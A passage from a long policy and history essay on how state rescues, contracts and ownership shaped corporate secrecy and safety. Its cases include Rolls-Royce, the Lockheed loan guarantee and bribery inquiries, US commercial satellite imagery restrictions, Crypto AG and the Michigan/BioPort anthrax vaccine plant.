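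Parliament could track the money through these arrangements, but it learned much less about how ministers used their power over the company. The rules for using that power were in a memorandum between the government and the company. It was unpublished until 4 June 1974, when Tony Benn, by then industry secretary, printed it in Hansard (1974) in reply to an MP's written question. The directors were to behave as far as possible like the board of a private company and earn a commercial return. They needed the government's agreement before moving into a new line of business or selling a significant part of the firm, and they had to consult the minister before appointing a chairman. The government had three roles, as "sole shareholder, banker, and principal customer", and the company would give it the information it needed for each. The memorandum contains nothing about informing Parliament.

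As Labour's spokesman in 1971, Benn had called for a White Paper on the facts of the collapse. He could publish the memorandum because Labour returned to office in 1974. A Conservative minister might have given the same answer to the same question, but nobody outside government could have known what to ask for. The government, as owner, alone decided what to release.

On the same day another MP asked Benn whether he would compensate Rolls-Royce for contracts the government had required it to cancel. The contracts were to maintain aircraft engines for Chile, where the armed forces had seized power the year before. Benn answered only "No." Ministers could evidently override the company's commercial judgement, and the memorandum allowed this by expecting the company to take account of declared government policy. An MP could also make the responsible minister answer for the decision on the public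 record, as no American official did for Lockheed's contracts.

Parliament had more trouble finding out why the company had collapsed. In the debate of 26 February 1971, Whitehead called for a select committee to investigate, complaining that ministers had still not said whether Lockheed or the airlines had ever threatened to claim penalties, or what advice the government had taken on American law. MPs also disagreed about the £42 million offered in November, and had to rely on a newspaper's account of the contract. The Times had reported that the best legal opinion in the City was that the government had to pay the money whatever the accountants found, while Corfield had told the House that the offer was conditional. Corfield preferred to leave such questions to inspectors under the Companies Act, who reported in 1973.

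Another difficulty with state ownership was that the company could appeal over its supervisor's head. The original memorandum gave the chairman access to the responsible minister at all times, and a firm as important as Rolls-Royce could make good use of that. In 1976 the government transferred its shares to the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company meant to supervise such firms at arm's length. Rolls-Royce's chairman, Sir Kenneth Keith, objected to the supervision. In November 1979 a new Conservative government moved the company back under a ministry, and the entire Board resigned.

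In the Lords debate of 1971, Baroness Gaitskell asked whether the government was buying the freehold of Rolls-Royce or taking a short lease until the company was in working order. Corfield told the Commons that the government did not intend to keep the company indefinitely, and that turning the pieces into an efficient business would take at least a year. The government owned it for 16 years, then sold it on the stock market in May 1987 for about £1.36 billion, keeping a single special share that let it prevent foreign control. After the sale, the company reported to its shareholders, and ministers no longer had to answer for how it was run.

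### The terms of the Lockheed guarantee

Congress gave the power to guarantee loans to an Emergency Loan Guarantee Board made up of the Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board could guarantee a loan only if it found that the borrower's difficulties would otherwise seriously harm the national or a regional economy, that the borrower could not get credit on reasonable terms, and that the borrower would probably be able to repay. The lender also had to certify that it would not make the loan without the guarantee. Defence was not one of the tests, although Lockheed was the country's largest defence contractor. Any major business could apply, but only Lockheed did.

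The government attached conditions that a careful bank would want. While Lockheed owed money on the guaranteed loans, it could not pay dividends on its ordinary shares or repay its other debts to the same banks without the board's approval. It needed written consent for mergers and major new civil projects, and had to submit a spending plan before each loan. It also pledged the shares of five subsidiaries and some of its machinery, and the banks agreed that the government would be repaid from this collateral before they were.

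Lockheed paid a fee of 2.3 per cent a year on the guaranteed debt. Under the Act, the fee plus the interest had to at least match what the normal market would charge for a similar risk. But the banks had refused to lend without a guarantee, so there was no market price to copy and the board had to use its judgement. If the government expected to recover half of a defaulted loan, the fee would cover a default risk of 4.6 per cent a year, or a higher risk if the pledged assets were worth more than half the loan.

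Lockheed had expected to borrow $150 million, but TriStar costs ran higher and the Pentagon paid more slowly than planned, and the guaranteed debt stood at $195 million in early 1976. It had fallen to $80 million by April 1977, according to GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977). On 14 October 1977 Lockheed and its 24 banks replaced the guarantee with an ordinary $100 million credit line, which Lockheed used to pay off the last $60 million. According to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978), the board had collected $26.5 million in fees and earned $4.9 million in interest, against costs of $0.9 million. The Treasury therefore made about $30.5 million and never had to pay a lender, though a good result on one loan is weak evidence that the fee was high enough for the risk.

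### GAO and the guarantee board

GAO ran into resistance before it had looked at Lockheed's books. On 16 September 1971, two days after the government signed the guarantee, its staff met the board's secretary, who questioned whether GAO could review the board's decisions. Elmer Staats, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, then wrote to Connally, the board's chairman, to ask when he could see its records (GAO, *B-169300*, 1971). In December Connally declined to give GAO any information about the board's work.

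The board accepted that GAO could audit Lockheed, but not that it could examine how the board had reached its own decisions. The board's lawyers pointed out that the 1921 law GAO relied on was about receiving and spending public money. They cited attorneys general who had denied that GAO could go behind an agency's decisions, and they said that officials would not get frank advice if auditors could read it. The board also argued that Congress had already decided how to supervise the guarantee, with GAO auditing the borrower and the board reporting on itself. GAO replied that the 1921 law gave it access to any agency document, with one stated exception for certain foreign-affairs spending, and that nobody could add further exceptions by implication.

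GAO had the better case on the wording, but a guarantee fits awkwardly into a law about public spending because no money leaves the Treasury unless the borrower defaults. GAO was having much the same argument with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The corporation would open its administrative accounts to GAO but not its reports on the banks it insured. In May 1972, Robert Keller, Staats's deputy, told a House subcommittee that GAO could not report on the insurer's finances without assessing the banks whose failures the corporation might have to pay for (*Statement of Robert F. Keller*, 1972). A loan guarantee poses the same problem. The accounts will show that nothing has been spent, and the useful records are the ones that explain why officials thought the borrower would repay.

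The banking committees of both houses of Congress then pressed the board, which released some correspondence and some financial analysis by its agent, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The board made clear that it was not conceding any right. From these papers GAO concluded that the board had obeyed the law and followed the agent's recommendations. A year later, GAO's 1973 report *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* based the same conclusion on "the records made available to us". That is a serious qualification, because the board had chosen the records.

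### The foreign payments

On 25 August 1975 the Senate Banking Committee heard that Lockheed had paid at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organisations in the five years to 1974 to win business. Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, admitted that some of the money had gone to promote the TriStar, but he would not say how much or who had received it. Senator William Proxmire, the committee's chairman, objected that federally guaranteed loans were helping to pay for building the aircraft. Three days later he asked GAO to get the recipients' names.

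GAO had been auditing Lockheed for almost four years by then and had not reported the payments. Its methods were unlikely to find them. In January 1972 Staats had told the congressional committees that the audit would concentrate on decisions that could affect repayment, would not routinely check purchase invoices, and would rely heavily on Lockheed's own accountants. According to Staats (1976), in *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, company officials said that those accountants and some directors did not know how Lockheed promoted its foreign sales until mid-1975.

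Lockheed's finance chief, Roy Anderson, refused GAO's request on 26 September, writing, "We do not deem it advisable or prudent to comply." His main reason was the danger to sales. Lockheed had about $1.5 billion in foreign orders, and embarrassed governments might demand back the more than $300 million that customers had paid in advance. The orders included 24 TriStars worth more than $500 million, and a long interruption to production could end the programme. He added that some of the names in Lockheed's files came from hearsay, and that its competitors did not have to publish such names. Lockheed would give these details to government agencies only if they could guarantee complete confidentiality, and Anderson doubted that they could.

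Anderson also used GAO's own account of its job against it. Staats had defined the audit as a check on anything that might weaken Lockheed's ability to repay. Anderson argued that publishing the names would do that, and so would defeat the purpose of the law GAO was relying on. The argument is clever and has some force, but the guarantee agreement that Lockheed had signed let GAO inspect any records that GAO, "in its or their sole discretion", thought necessary. Anderson cited this clause in his letter without mentioning that it left the decision to GAO.

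His stronger point was that the foreign orders themselves had paid for the commissions. That may be correct as bookkeeping, but a company with one bank balance can use guaranteed loans to build aeroplanes, which keeps other cash free for commissions.

### A right without a subpoena

Staats told the committee in February 1976 that GAO had a legal and contractual right to the information, but that without the power to issue a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testify, it had "no ready and direct method" of getting it. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks military suppliers' bills, had no more success. Lockheed denied charging any of the payments to US government contracts and promised to cooperate with a check. But without the names and amounts, the agency had to search several years of overhead charges, which GAO concluded was too slow and expensive to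 continue.

A federal court enforced the SEC's subpoena against Lockheed but kept control of the documents, which did not become public. The judge barred disclosure to anyone except a grand jury until the SEC had given Lockheed and interested government agencies ten days' notice and the court had ruled on any objection. The SEC's chairman sat on the guarantee board, so one board member's agency had gone to court for documents that Congress's auditor of the guarantee could not read.

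The SEC could also put pressure on Lockheed through its shareholders. Lockheed's banks had agreed to convert some of their loans into preferred shares, which would have saved it a good deal of interest, but the shareholders had to approve the plan. Lockheed could not hold the shareholder meeting until it agreed with the SEC on how much to disclose about the payments, and it had already postponed the meeting three times. This ordinary rule for companies with public shareholders put more pressure on Lockheed than the special audit clause in the guarantee law did.

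The guarantee board was also in a strong position. In May 1975 it had extended the guarantee to the end of 1977, and Lockheed then expected to need more time after that. The board could have made its next consent conditional on GAO seeing the records, but Staats reported no such attempt. Its power was limited, however, because withdrawing its support altogether might have caused the default it was there to prevent.

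### Does a state that needs repayment still want disclosure?

A guarantor loses money if the borrower fails, so it has a reason to help the borrower keep damaging facts quiet. GAO felt some of this pressure. Its January 1976 report repeated Lockheed's belief that full disclosure could jeopardize almost $4 billion of forecast foreign sales, and Staats warned that the government's inquiries might upset the company's forecasts. GAO still kept asking for the names, as did the SEC and the Senate committee. None of the three stood to lose money if Lockheed defaulted.

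It is unclear how much the Treasury itself stood to lose. The guaranteed debt was $195 million. The pledged assets had a book value of $190 million, though tax assessors had valued one part of them at $234 million, against its book value of $85 million. GAO thought the government's position was adequately protected, but warned that a forced sale could bring in less. If GAO was right, most of the loss from cancelled orders would have fallen on Lockheed's shareholders and on the banks, which had another $400 million outstanding with no guarantee. If the US government had owned Lockheed, as Britain owned Rolls-Royce, it would have lost money directly on every cancelled order, and it would also have controlled the files.

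Some of the pressure for secrecy came from diplomatic concerns unrelated to the loans. Senator Frank Church's subcommittee on multinational corporations was also investigating Lockheed. In September 1975 he released documents with the names of foreign officials removed, explaining that he did not want to undercut American foreign policy. In November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked the Justice Department to tell the court that naming foreign officials too early could do serious harm abroad.

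The names began to come out anyway, at hearings of Church's subcommittee in February 1976. Haughton and Lockheed's president resigned that month. In July Tokyo prosecutors arrested Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister, and a court later convicted him of taking a bribe to help sell TriStars to the airline All Nippon Airways. The publicity was about as bad as Anderson had feared, but it affected repayment less than he had suggested. In December 1974, before the scandal, Lockheed had forecast that it would still owe $118 million of guaranteed debt at the end of 1977. The company may well have lost sales through the scandal, but it had repaid all its guaranteed debt by October 1977, so the government lost no money.

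### Did the rescue expose the payments?

The guarantee had little to do with the discovery of the payments. In 1973, Watergate investigators found that companies had made illegal contributions to Nixon's re-election campaign. SEC staff traced the money through secret accounts and found that some of it was going abroad. The aircraft maker Northrop and Gulf Oil also had to explain their foreign payments in 1975, though neither had a federal rescue. By 1977, more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments, and only Lockheed had a guarantee under the 1971 Act.

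The guarantee did not start the practice at Lockheed either, since the five years covered by the $22 million began in 1970. The guarantee may have strengthened the temptation, however. In 1972 the company thought it had to sell about 275 TriStars to recover its costs, and it had firm orders for 117. But no record separates payments Lockheed made because of the rescue from ones it would have made anyway.

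The rescue probably did increase the attention the payments received. Proxmire's committee was responsible for the guarantee law, which gave him grounds to question Haughton in public and to have GAO seek the names. Because taxpayers backed the company's loans, the bribes concerned public money as well as business ethics. Without the guarantee, the SEC and Church's subcommittee would still have investigated, but the Banking Committee would have had a much weaker reason to do so.

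Lockheed had maintained throughout that its payments broke no American law. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which President Carter signed in December 1977, two months after the guarantee ended, made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. It also required companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and proper internal controls, because the secret accounts had hidden the payments from auditors and directors. These duties apply whether or not a company has received state help, and the SEC can use its subpoenas to enforce them.

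Congress strengthened GAO in 1980 by letting the Comptroller General subpoena records from private parties when a statute or agreement already gave GAO access to them. The Comptroller General could also sue federal agencies that withheld records, with some exceptions. If GAO had held these powers in the 1970s, it could have taken both Lockheed and the guarantee board to court.

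## Secrecy when the state becomes the main customer

Lockheed withheld the names of the people it had paid abroad because it wanted to protect its sales. A firm may also withhold information because the state wants it to. A state that supports a firm can arrange this by classifying the information, requiring secrecy in a contract or licence, or secretly owning the firm.

Legal classification makes it a crime to disclose certain information, such as the design of uranium enrichment centrifuges or spy satellite images. Outsiders cannot read classified material, but they usually know it exists, and legislators and auditors with security clearances can sometimes read it.

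Contract and licence terms depend on the firm's agreement. The firm may promise to sell a product only to the state, or accept a licence that lets officials interrupt its sales. When the firm has agreed to stay silent, a court has little to review.

With concealed ownership, the state owns the firm through intermediaries and customers take it for an independent business, so nobody outside knows to ask about the state's role.

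Commercial satellite imagery is a good industry for studying how state money affects secrecy. The US government has been its regulator, its largest customer and at times an owner of satellites, and outsiders can easily check whether a picture is on sale.

### Landsat goes private and comes back

Landsat is a series of American civil satellites that have photographed the world's land since 1972. In 1984 Congress decided to privatise it. The government chose EOSAT, a joint venture of General Electric and Hughes Aircraft, to run the two working satellites, sell their pictures and build two more satellites with the help of subsidies. Sales never reached the forecasts, according to NASA. EOSAT restricted the distribution of the images because it relied on selling copies and could not let customers give them away.

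The Pentagon had rules to keep Landsat pictures too coarse for military use. France had no such rules for SPOT, a satellite it launched in 1986 with generous subsidies. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, news organisations soon used SPOT as their own reconnaissance satellite, while EOSAT, the American company that sold Landsat pictures, "limped from one financial crisis to the next". The Pentagon's limits therefore hurt EOSAT without keeping detailed pictures out of the newspapers.

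Congress gave up on commercialising Landsat in the *Land Remote Sensing Act* (1992). It wrote that full commercialisation was impossible "within the foreseeable future" and that uncertain funding had put Landsat's future in doubt. Returning the satellites to federal management, as the Act did, came close to nationalising a failing service, though the state had never stopped paying for it.

Landsat became more open under public management, but slowly. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1992 that public management would not settle how to price and distribute the data, and the government did not make the whole archive free until 2008. Public ownership allowed this openness but did not guarantee it. It helped that civilian agencies ran the programme for scientists and farmers, and that Landsat's images are too coarse to show a tank, since each pixel in most of them covers a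 square 30 metres across.

### Contracts that kept the imagery firms alive

Private companies wanted to sell much finer satellite pictures. Since 1992 every American operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a civilian agency. These licences let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). A 2020 rule change required any restriction to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

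By 2001 three American companies were in the satellite imagery business: Space Imaging, DigitalGlobe and ORBIMAGE. They had expected most of their revenue to come from commercial customers, but there were too few. ORBIMAGE also lost a satellite in a failed launch in September 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

The intelligence agency that buys imagery for the US government, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), then became the industry's main support. Under its ClearView programme, it guaranteed minimum purchases from all three companies, worth up to $500 million each. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *ClearView Arrangements Awarded to Three Remote Sensing Firms*, these commitments were meant to give the companies financial stability as well as to supply the government with imagery.

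ORBIMAGE left bankruptcy on the last day of 2003 without most of its debt. Three months later it won a ClearView contract worth $26.7 million over 22 months, as Satellite Today's *ORBIMAGE Rises From Bankruptcy* (2004) reported. A larger contract, under a programme called NextView, would help pay for a new satellite. DigitalGlobe had already won one NextView contract, and the government offered a second to have two competing suppliers. Satellite Today's *Feds May Decide Remote-Sensing Survivor* (2004) predicted that the losing bidder would struggle to survive, since no commercial customer could offer comparable revenue.

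ORBIMAGE won on 30 September 2004. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA Awards NextView Second Vendor Agreement* (2004) put the value at about $500 million over four years, or $10.4 million a month, against $1.2 million a month under the earlier contract. Space Imaging lost, and ORBIMAGE bought it in 2006 to form GeoEye. GeoEye merged into DigitalGlobe in 2013 after the government cut its spending on imagery. DigitalGlobe later became Maxar and is now called Vantor. So the prediction was right, but the government's plan to keep two competing suppliers lasted less than ten years.

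As with Iridium, a court cleared ORBIMAGE's debts and a defence contract supplied its income. NextView is harder to call a rescue, because a solvent rival had received the same terms. It rescued the industry more than it rescued ORBIMAGE. In return, the government got assured access, priority in directing the satellite, and the right to share pictures widely among its own partners (Satellite Today, 2004). The company remained free to sell to others.

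### Buying the pictures of Afghanistan

The government had already obtained exclusive use of a company's satellite images during the war in Afghanistan. Space Imaging's Ikonos satellite could show objects one metre across, and the company had been selling its images to newspapers and broadcasters for $500 each, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. After the US began bombing on 7 October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency, NGA's predecessor, bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the war zone, backdated to the first day of bombing.

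AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reported in its magazine that the agency paid more than $1.9 million for exclusivity. In return, Space Imaging agreed not to "sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the pictures to anyone else. The agency paid another $20 per square kilometre for the pictures themselves, so one complete set covering Afghanistan would have cost about $13 million more. UPI (2001) gave the initial price as more than $1 million, and reported in November that a 30-day extension would keep the images from the public until at least 5 January 2002. It called the deal "checkbook shutter control" and described Space Imaging as struggling.

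Space Imaging was short of cash and would have had to sell 3,800 pictures to the press to earn $1.9 million, so it had little reason to refuse.

The government could have used shutter control for free, but buying the images left no order to challenge in court. Press organisations had argued since the 1990s that a shutter-control order would be prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts almost never allow. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast news directors had promised to challenge the first order. The purchase also gave the military images that it could share more freely than those from its classified satellites.

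The motive is in dispute. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay dated the decision to 11 October, after reports of heavy civilian casualties from a raid near Jalalabad, and noted that Ikonos pictures could have shown bodies on the ground. The Pentagon said it wanted sole access so that the campaign would succeed. The timing fits an attempt to hide casualties, but the deal may also have taken a few days to negotiate.

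France got the same result even though its seller was not struggling. FlightGlobal reported that the French government barred Spot Image, the company that sold SPOT's pictures, from selling any of Afghanistan to anyone else and became their only customer. A government at war can demand secrecy from a healthy firm too. Space Imaging's weak finances made secrecy cheaper for the US and let it avoid giving an order that it might have had to defend.

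### Ukraine's access in March 2025

On 6 March 2025 Ukrainian forces lost access to a portal through which NGA shares commercial imagery bought by the US government. President Trump had just paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv. Seyler (2025) reported that NGA told ABC News it had suspended access to follow the administration's directive on support to Ukraine. The portal also serves more than 55 other partner countries, and Maxar was its main contractor.

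The suspension did not affect the companies' own sales. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that officials had not stopped the companies from photographing Ukraine, and that Kyiv could still buy images from them directly. European Space Imaging, a Munich firm that sells Maxar's images, said in *EUSI Confirms Uninterrupted Satellite Imagery Support for Ukraine and European Security* (2025) that its deliveries to Ukraine continued. Washington had stopped giving Ukraine images that the US government had bought, which required neither a licence order nor a new contract. Ukraine regained access to those images on 12 March, a day after American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

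The six days alarmed other buyers. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Vantor and its competitors saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging satellites. Ukraine did not move away from American suppliers. By June 2026, Vantor's pictures could reach a soldier's tablet within 15 minutes of being taken, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action (2026).

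Ukraine ran into the same problem with communications in October 2026. A defence ministry official in Kyiv said that new limits on Starshield, a SpaceX satellite network that Ukraine uses on the Pentagon's terms, had "disrupted" several critical missions. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that the US military and ultimately President Trump decided on any limits, according to ABC News' *Ukraine faces loss of key US-affiliated satellite support* (2026). The limits began to loosen within hours.

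### The Middle East blackout of 2026

The widest restriction so far began during the American and Israeli war against Iran. In the first days, news organisations used commercial pictures, many from the San Francisco company Planet Labs, to show damage to US bases and to show that an American strike had probably hit an elementary school, killing 175 people. On 6 March 2026 Planet announced a four-day hold on new pictures of the Gulf. It extended the hold to two weeks on 11 March and made it indefinite on 4 April. Shakil (2026) reported that Planet was complying with a request the US government had made to all imagery providers. Planet called the request voluntary in its email to customers.

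Satellite companies' dependence on government money may give force to a request to restrict access to imagery, even though the request is neither a classification order nor a contract term. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who works with satellite imagery, and the journalist Zach Toombs argued in a New York Times essay that the government's requests carry weight because it is the companies' largest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025. The argument is plausible but hard to prove. Planet may have restricted access because it feared for its licence, or because it sincerely worried that Iran would use its pictures to aim missiles at American troops. Vantor also restricted access, but said that it was following its own policies and had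 received no explicit request.

The European Union's response offers a rough comparison. The EU publishes images from its Copernicus satellites for free and does not depend on American contracts or licences. After a US diplomatic request on 26 May, EU foreign ministers agreed to delay images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours, the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported. Planet's customers waited months, but Copernicus images are also much coarser, so there was less to protect.

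There is a good case for some delay, since a recent picture of a base could help an enemy choose a target. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would solve that problem and that an indefinite hold was harder to justify. Lair guessed that the real reason was embarrassment over what the pictures had revealed. The government has not given a public explanation.

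The blackout also failed to keep the damage secret. The Washington Post found 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Its reporters started with 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Copernicus pictures, as Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign sellers, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped supplying. American limits mostly moved the business abroad, as they had with SPOT in the 1980s.

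SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery, but access was still partial in November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate imagery companies that work with the government.

### How much public access owes to state money

Over the same decades the public gained far more than it lost. In the 1980s most Landsat images had 30-metre pixels. SPOT offered 10 metres in 1986, Ikonos one metre in 1999, and NextView aimed for half a metre. Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026) reports that Vantor now sells 30-centimetre images and plans satellites that will reach 20 centimetres. One 30-metre Landsat pixel covers the same area as 10,000 of Vantor's current pixels. In 2001 only classified satellites,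 at about 10 centimetres, could show this much detail. Planet photographs most of the world's land every day. A newspaper can now check a government's account of an air strike within hours, unless its access to the images has been cut off.

State purchases probably did much to make the sharpest American images possible. When ORBIMAGE won its NextView contract, it announced that the deal would provide long-term income and capital for its next satellite (ORBIMAGE, 2004). The company launched that satellite in 2008, and Google used its images in online maps. Without NextView, ORBIMAGE and Space Imaging might both have closed, though DigitalGlobe, which had its own contract, would probably have kept selling. The purchases therefore gave the public a second supplier for some years, and perhaps lower prices and faster improvement.

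Defence contracts don't explain the whole trend. Six years before ClearView, *The Landsat Legacy* (Williamson, 1997) attributed the growing market largely to powerful personal computers and mapping software. Planet started with venture capital. European taxpayers paid for Copernicus, and American taxpayers for Landsat, to publish images rather than gather intelligence. Defence budgets matter more for newer products such as radar images, which show the ground through cloud and at night. Breaking Defense reported that the US government has been their biggest buyer since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

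State contracts can pay for images that everyone sees in peacetime, but they can also make companies reluctant to publish them in a war. Counting the images on sale in an average year misses this, because the images matter most in the weeks when the state most wants to hide them. Customers at least knew that images were missing, because Planet emailed them, and they could turn to Airbus or Copernicus instead.

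### Crypto AG, whose customers did not know

Crypto AG's customers had no such warning. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the Swiss company, which sold cipher machines to governments worldwide. The agencies had the machines designed to let them read many customers' messages. The company was profitable, so the purchase was not a rescue. But a state that takes over a failing firm could also hide its ownership, and Crypto AG is the best-documented example of what happens when such a secret comes out.

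The company lost some business on suspicion alone. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and accused him of spying. At least half a dozen governments then cancelled or suspended their contracts, according to a CIA history that The Washington Post described in February 2020. Iran soon started buying again. Replacing a country's cipher machines is expensive, and the company still had its reputation for Swiss neutrality.

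The newspaper's account, published with German and Swiss broadcasters, removed the doubt. By then the intelligence agencies no longer owned the business. The German service had sold its share in the 1990s, and the business was split up and sold in 2018. The exposure mostly hurt the new owner of its international arm, who denied knowing about the spying. Swiss authorities imposed export controls that threatened the firm's survival, according to Linux Adictos' *The CIA bought Crypto AG, a seller of cryptographic devices*. Because the controls coincided with the revelations, nobody can say how many customers would have left without them. Customers who had used the machines for decades could not make their old messages secret again.

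Swiss government ministers learned only in autumn 2019 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG. The Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 and had received intelligence through the arrangement, according to a parliamentary inquiry reported by SecurityWeek. The committee that supervises the intelligence services opened the inquiry in February 2020 and published its findings that November. It also blamed the government, saying that ministers should have found out sooner if they had supervised the service properly, Swissinfo reported.

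According to the inquiry's report, GPDel (2020), the secret outlasted changes of leadership inside the service. The director in 2019 ordered a review that summer, although his predecessor had told him nothing about the matter. The service then played down the affair instead of establishing whether the arrangement had been lawful. The defence ministry informed the government and the committee in November 2019, but still did not see that the matter called for political action. Newspapers reported the story three months later.

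## Safety culture in rescued vaccine and nuclear firms

The intelligence agencies that owned Crypto AG deliberately weakened its machines, but most dangerous faults in a factory or power station are accidental, and the staff usually notice them first. Whether staff report a hazard, and whether managers spend money on it, may depend on who keeps the firm in business.

The money hypothesis is that financial trouble erodes safety and a rescue restores it, so safety should worsen before a rescue and recover once public money arrives. The sponsor hypothesis is that a state tolerates safety lapses in making a product it needs, because an agency that stops a dangerous production line also cuts off its own supply. If so, lapses should last longest where the state needs the product most, however generously it pays.

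Under the regulator hypothesis, safety depends less on money or need than on inspectors who can stop the work and are independent of the sponsor, meaning that they don't buy the product, own the plant or answer to anyone who does. All three hypotheses could be partly true, but they lead to different advice. A government that believes the first should pay promptly, while one that believes the third should protect the inspectors before it pays anyone.

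### The anthrax vaccine plant under state ownership

From 1970 to 1998, the state of Michigan was the only licensed maker of anthrax vaccine in the United States and ran its plant in Lansing. Anthrax bacteria form spores that can kill people who inhale them, and the Pentagon regarded anthrax as the greatest biological threat to American troops. From 1988 the Pentagon supported the plant with contracts worth about $112 million, including options, according to *Contract Management* (Rodrigues, 1999), testimony to Congress by its auditor, GAO.

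In 1990 the plant replaced the glass vessel in which it grew the bacteria with two steel ones, and switched from ceramic to nylon filters. Michigan officials said they made both changes to raise output before the Gulf War. They told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines and the plants that make them, about the vessels but not the filters.

The Pentagon knew more about the filter change than the regulator did. *Anthrax Vaccine* (Kingsbury, 2001), another GAO testimony, describes an unpublished 1990 Pentagon study that found up to a hundred times more protective antigen, the ingredient that triggers immunity, in vaccine made after the change. When the Pentagon asked why, a plant official pointed to the filters. FDA officials said they were unaware of the change until GAO raised it in December 2000, and they had no copy of the study until GAO gave them one in October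 2001.

More antigen might have made a better vaccine. The study used a new test that nobody had separately validated, and nobody can repeat it because suitable samples from before 1990 no longer exist. In 2000 GAO surveyed National Guard and reserve members who had received the vaccine, and 85 per cent reported some reaction, compared with about 34 per cent in the product leaflet. Nobody can tell whether the filters affected the reaction rate. BioPort, which later bought the plant, maintained that the new filters met the original licence's specifications, and the FDA accepted them in July 2001.

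The FDA was independent of the Pentagon throughout, but its inspectors did not enter the anthrax production room until 1993, because the plant would not admit people who had not had the vaccine. Before then, they could review records but not watch production.

The agency became stricter during the 1990s. In March 1997, after finding many violations involving the plant's other products, it warned Michigan that it might revoke the plant's licences. The plant stopped making anthrax vaccine in January 1998 for a renovation that the Pentagon was helping to fund. The next month, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Anthrax Vaccine* (2002), inspectors found that the plant had never validated its anthrax process. Validation means documented evidence that a process reliably gives the same product.

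The plant's annual losses also grew, from $0.9 million in fiscal 1993 to $6.6 million in 1996. They may have made repairs harder, but the filter change came earlier and had a different motive.

### BioPort's privatisation and rescue

In September 1998 Michigan sold the plant to BioPort, a new company whose investors included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe. BioPort paid $3.25 million of the $25 million price in cash and owed the state the rest, partly as a share of future sales. The existing managers stayed. Eleven days after the sale, the Army ordered about 8.7 million doses for $29.4 million, to support a plan to vaccinate all 2.4 million military personnel.

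BioPort's plan depended on reopening the plant in January 1999 and selling vaccine to other customers. The plant reopened about five months late. BioPort had no income in the meantime, but it had agreed with Michigan to keep the whole workforce for a year. In June 1999 the Pentagon's contract auditors reported substantial doubt that the company could stay in business. Rodrigues blamed the company's "overly optimistic business plan". The Pentagon let BioPort sell 70,000 doses elsewhere before the company had met its obligations to the military.

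On 27 July 1999 an Army board granted its anthrax vaccine supplier emergency relief of $24.1 million net, including an interest-free advance of $18.7 million. *Defense Anthrax Vaccine Contracting* (Lieberman 2000), testimony to the Senate for the Pentagon's inspector general, describes the terms. For the two remaining years of the contract, the Army cut its order from 7.9 million doses to 4.6 million and raised the price to $10.64 a dose, from $4.36 in one year and $2.26 in the other. The total cost of the order rose from about $23 million to about $49 million.

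The original contract's fixed price held for ten months. BioPort had a soft budget constraint from the start because the Pentagon had no other supplier, and the company's owners had put in little more than $4 million of their own money, including about $1 million added after the purchase.

Rodrigues told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon and BioPort were in "a mutual dependency", since BioPort had no other customer that could keep it in business (House Committee on Government Reform, *Department of Defense's Sole-Source Anthrax Vaccine Procurement*, 1999). The subcommittee's majority staff took a harsher view, arguing that threats to stop production left the Pentagon unable to refuse demands for money (House Committee on Government Reform, *The Department of Defense Anthrax Vaccine Immunization Program*, 2000). The staff were right about price, but the Pentagon did get something in return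 on management. It stationed contract officials permanently in Lansing, and its auditors judged BioPort's accounting system adequate by June 2000.

The government had also agreed to cover BioPort's product liability, so the threat of lawsuits over a bad vaccine gave the owners little reason to be careful. When Representative Jan Schakowsky asked at the hearing what would hold the company accountable for quality, Rodrigues answered that it was mostly the FDA's approval process.

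### The FDA's refusal

BioPort could not release vaccine from the renovated plant until the FDA approved the renovation. When the Army granted BioPort relief, officials expected approval by the end of 1999. FDA inspectors visited that November. *Medical Readiness*, Schuster's GAO testimony of April 2000, reported 30 deficiencies, based on a Pentagon contractor's assessment of the inspection report. Lieberman's figure of about 40 also included problems the FDA found in BioPort's written application. The problems included weak validation, failures to investigate mistakes, and poor sterile handling.

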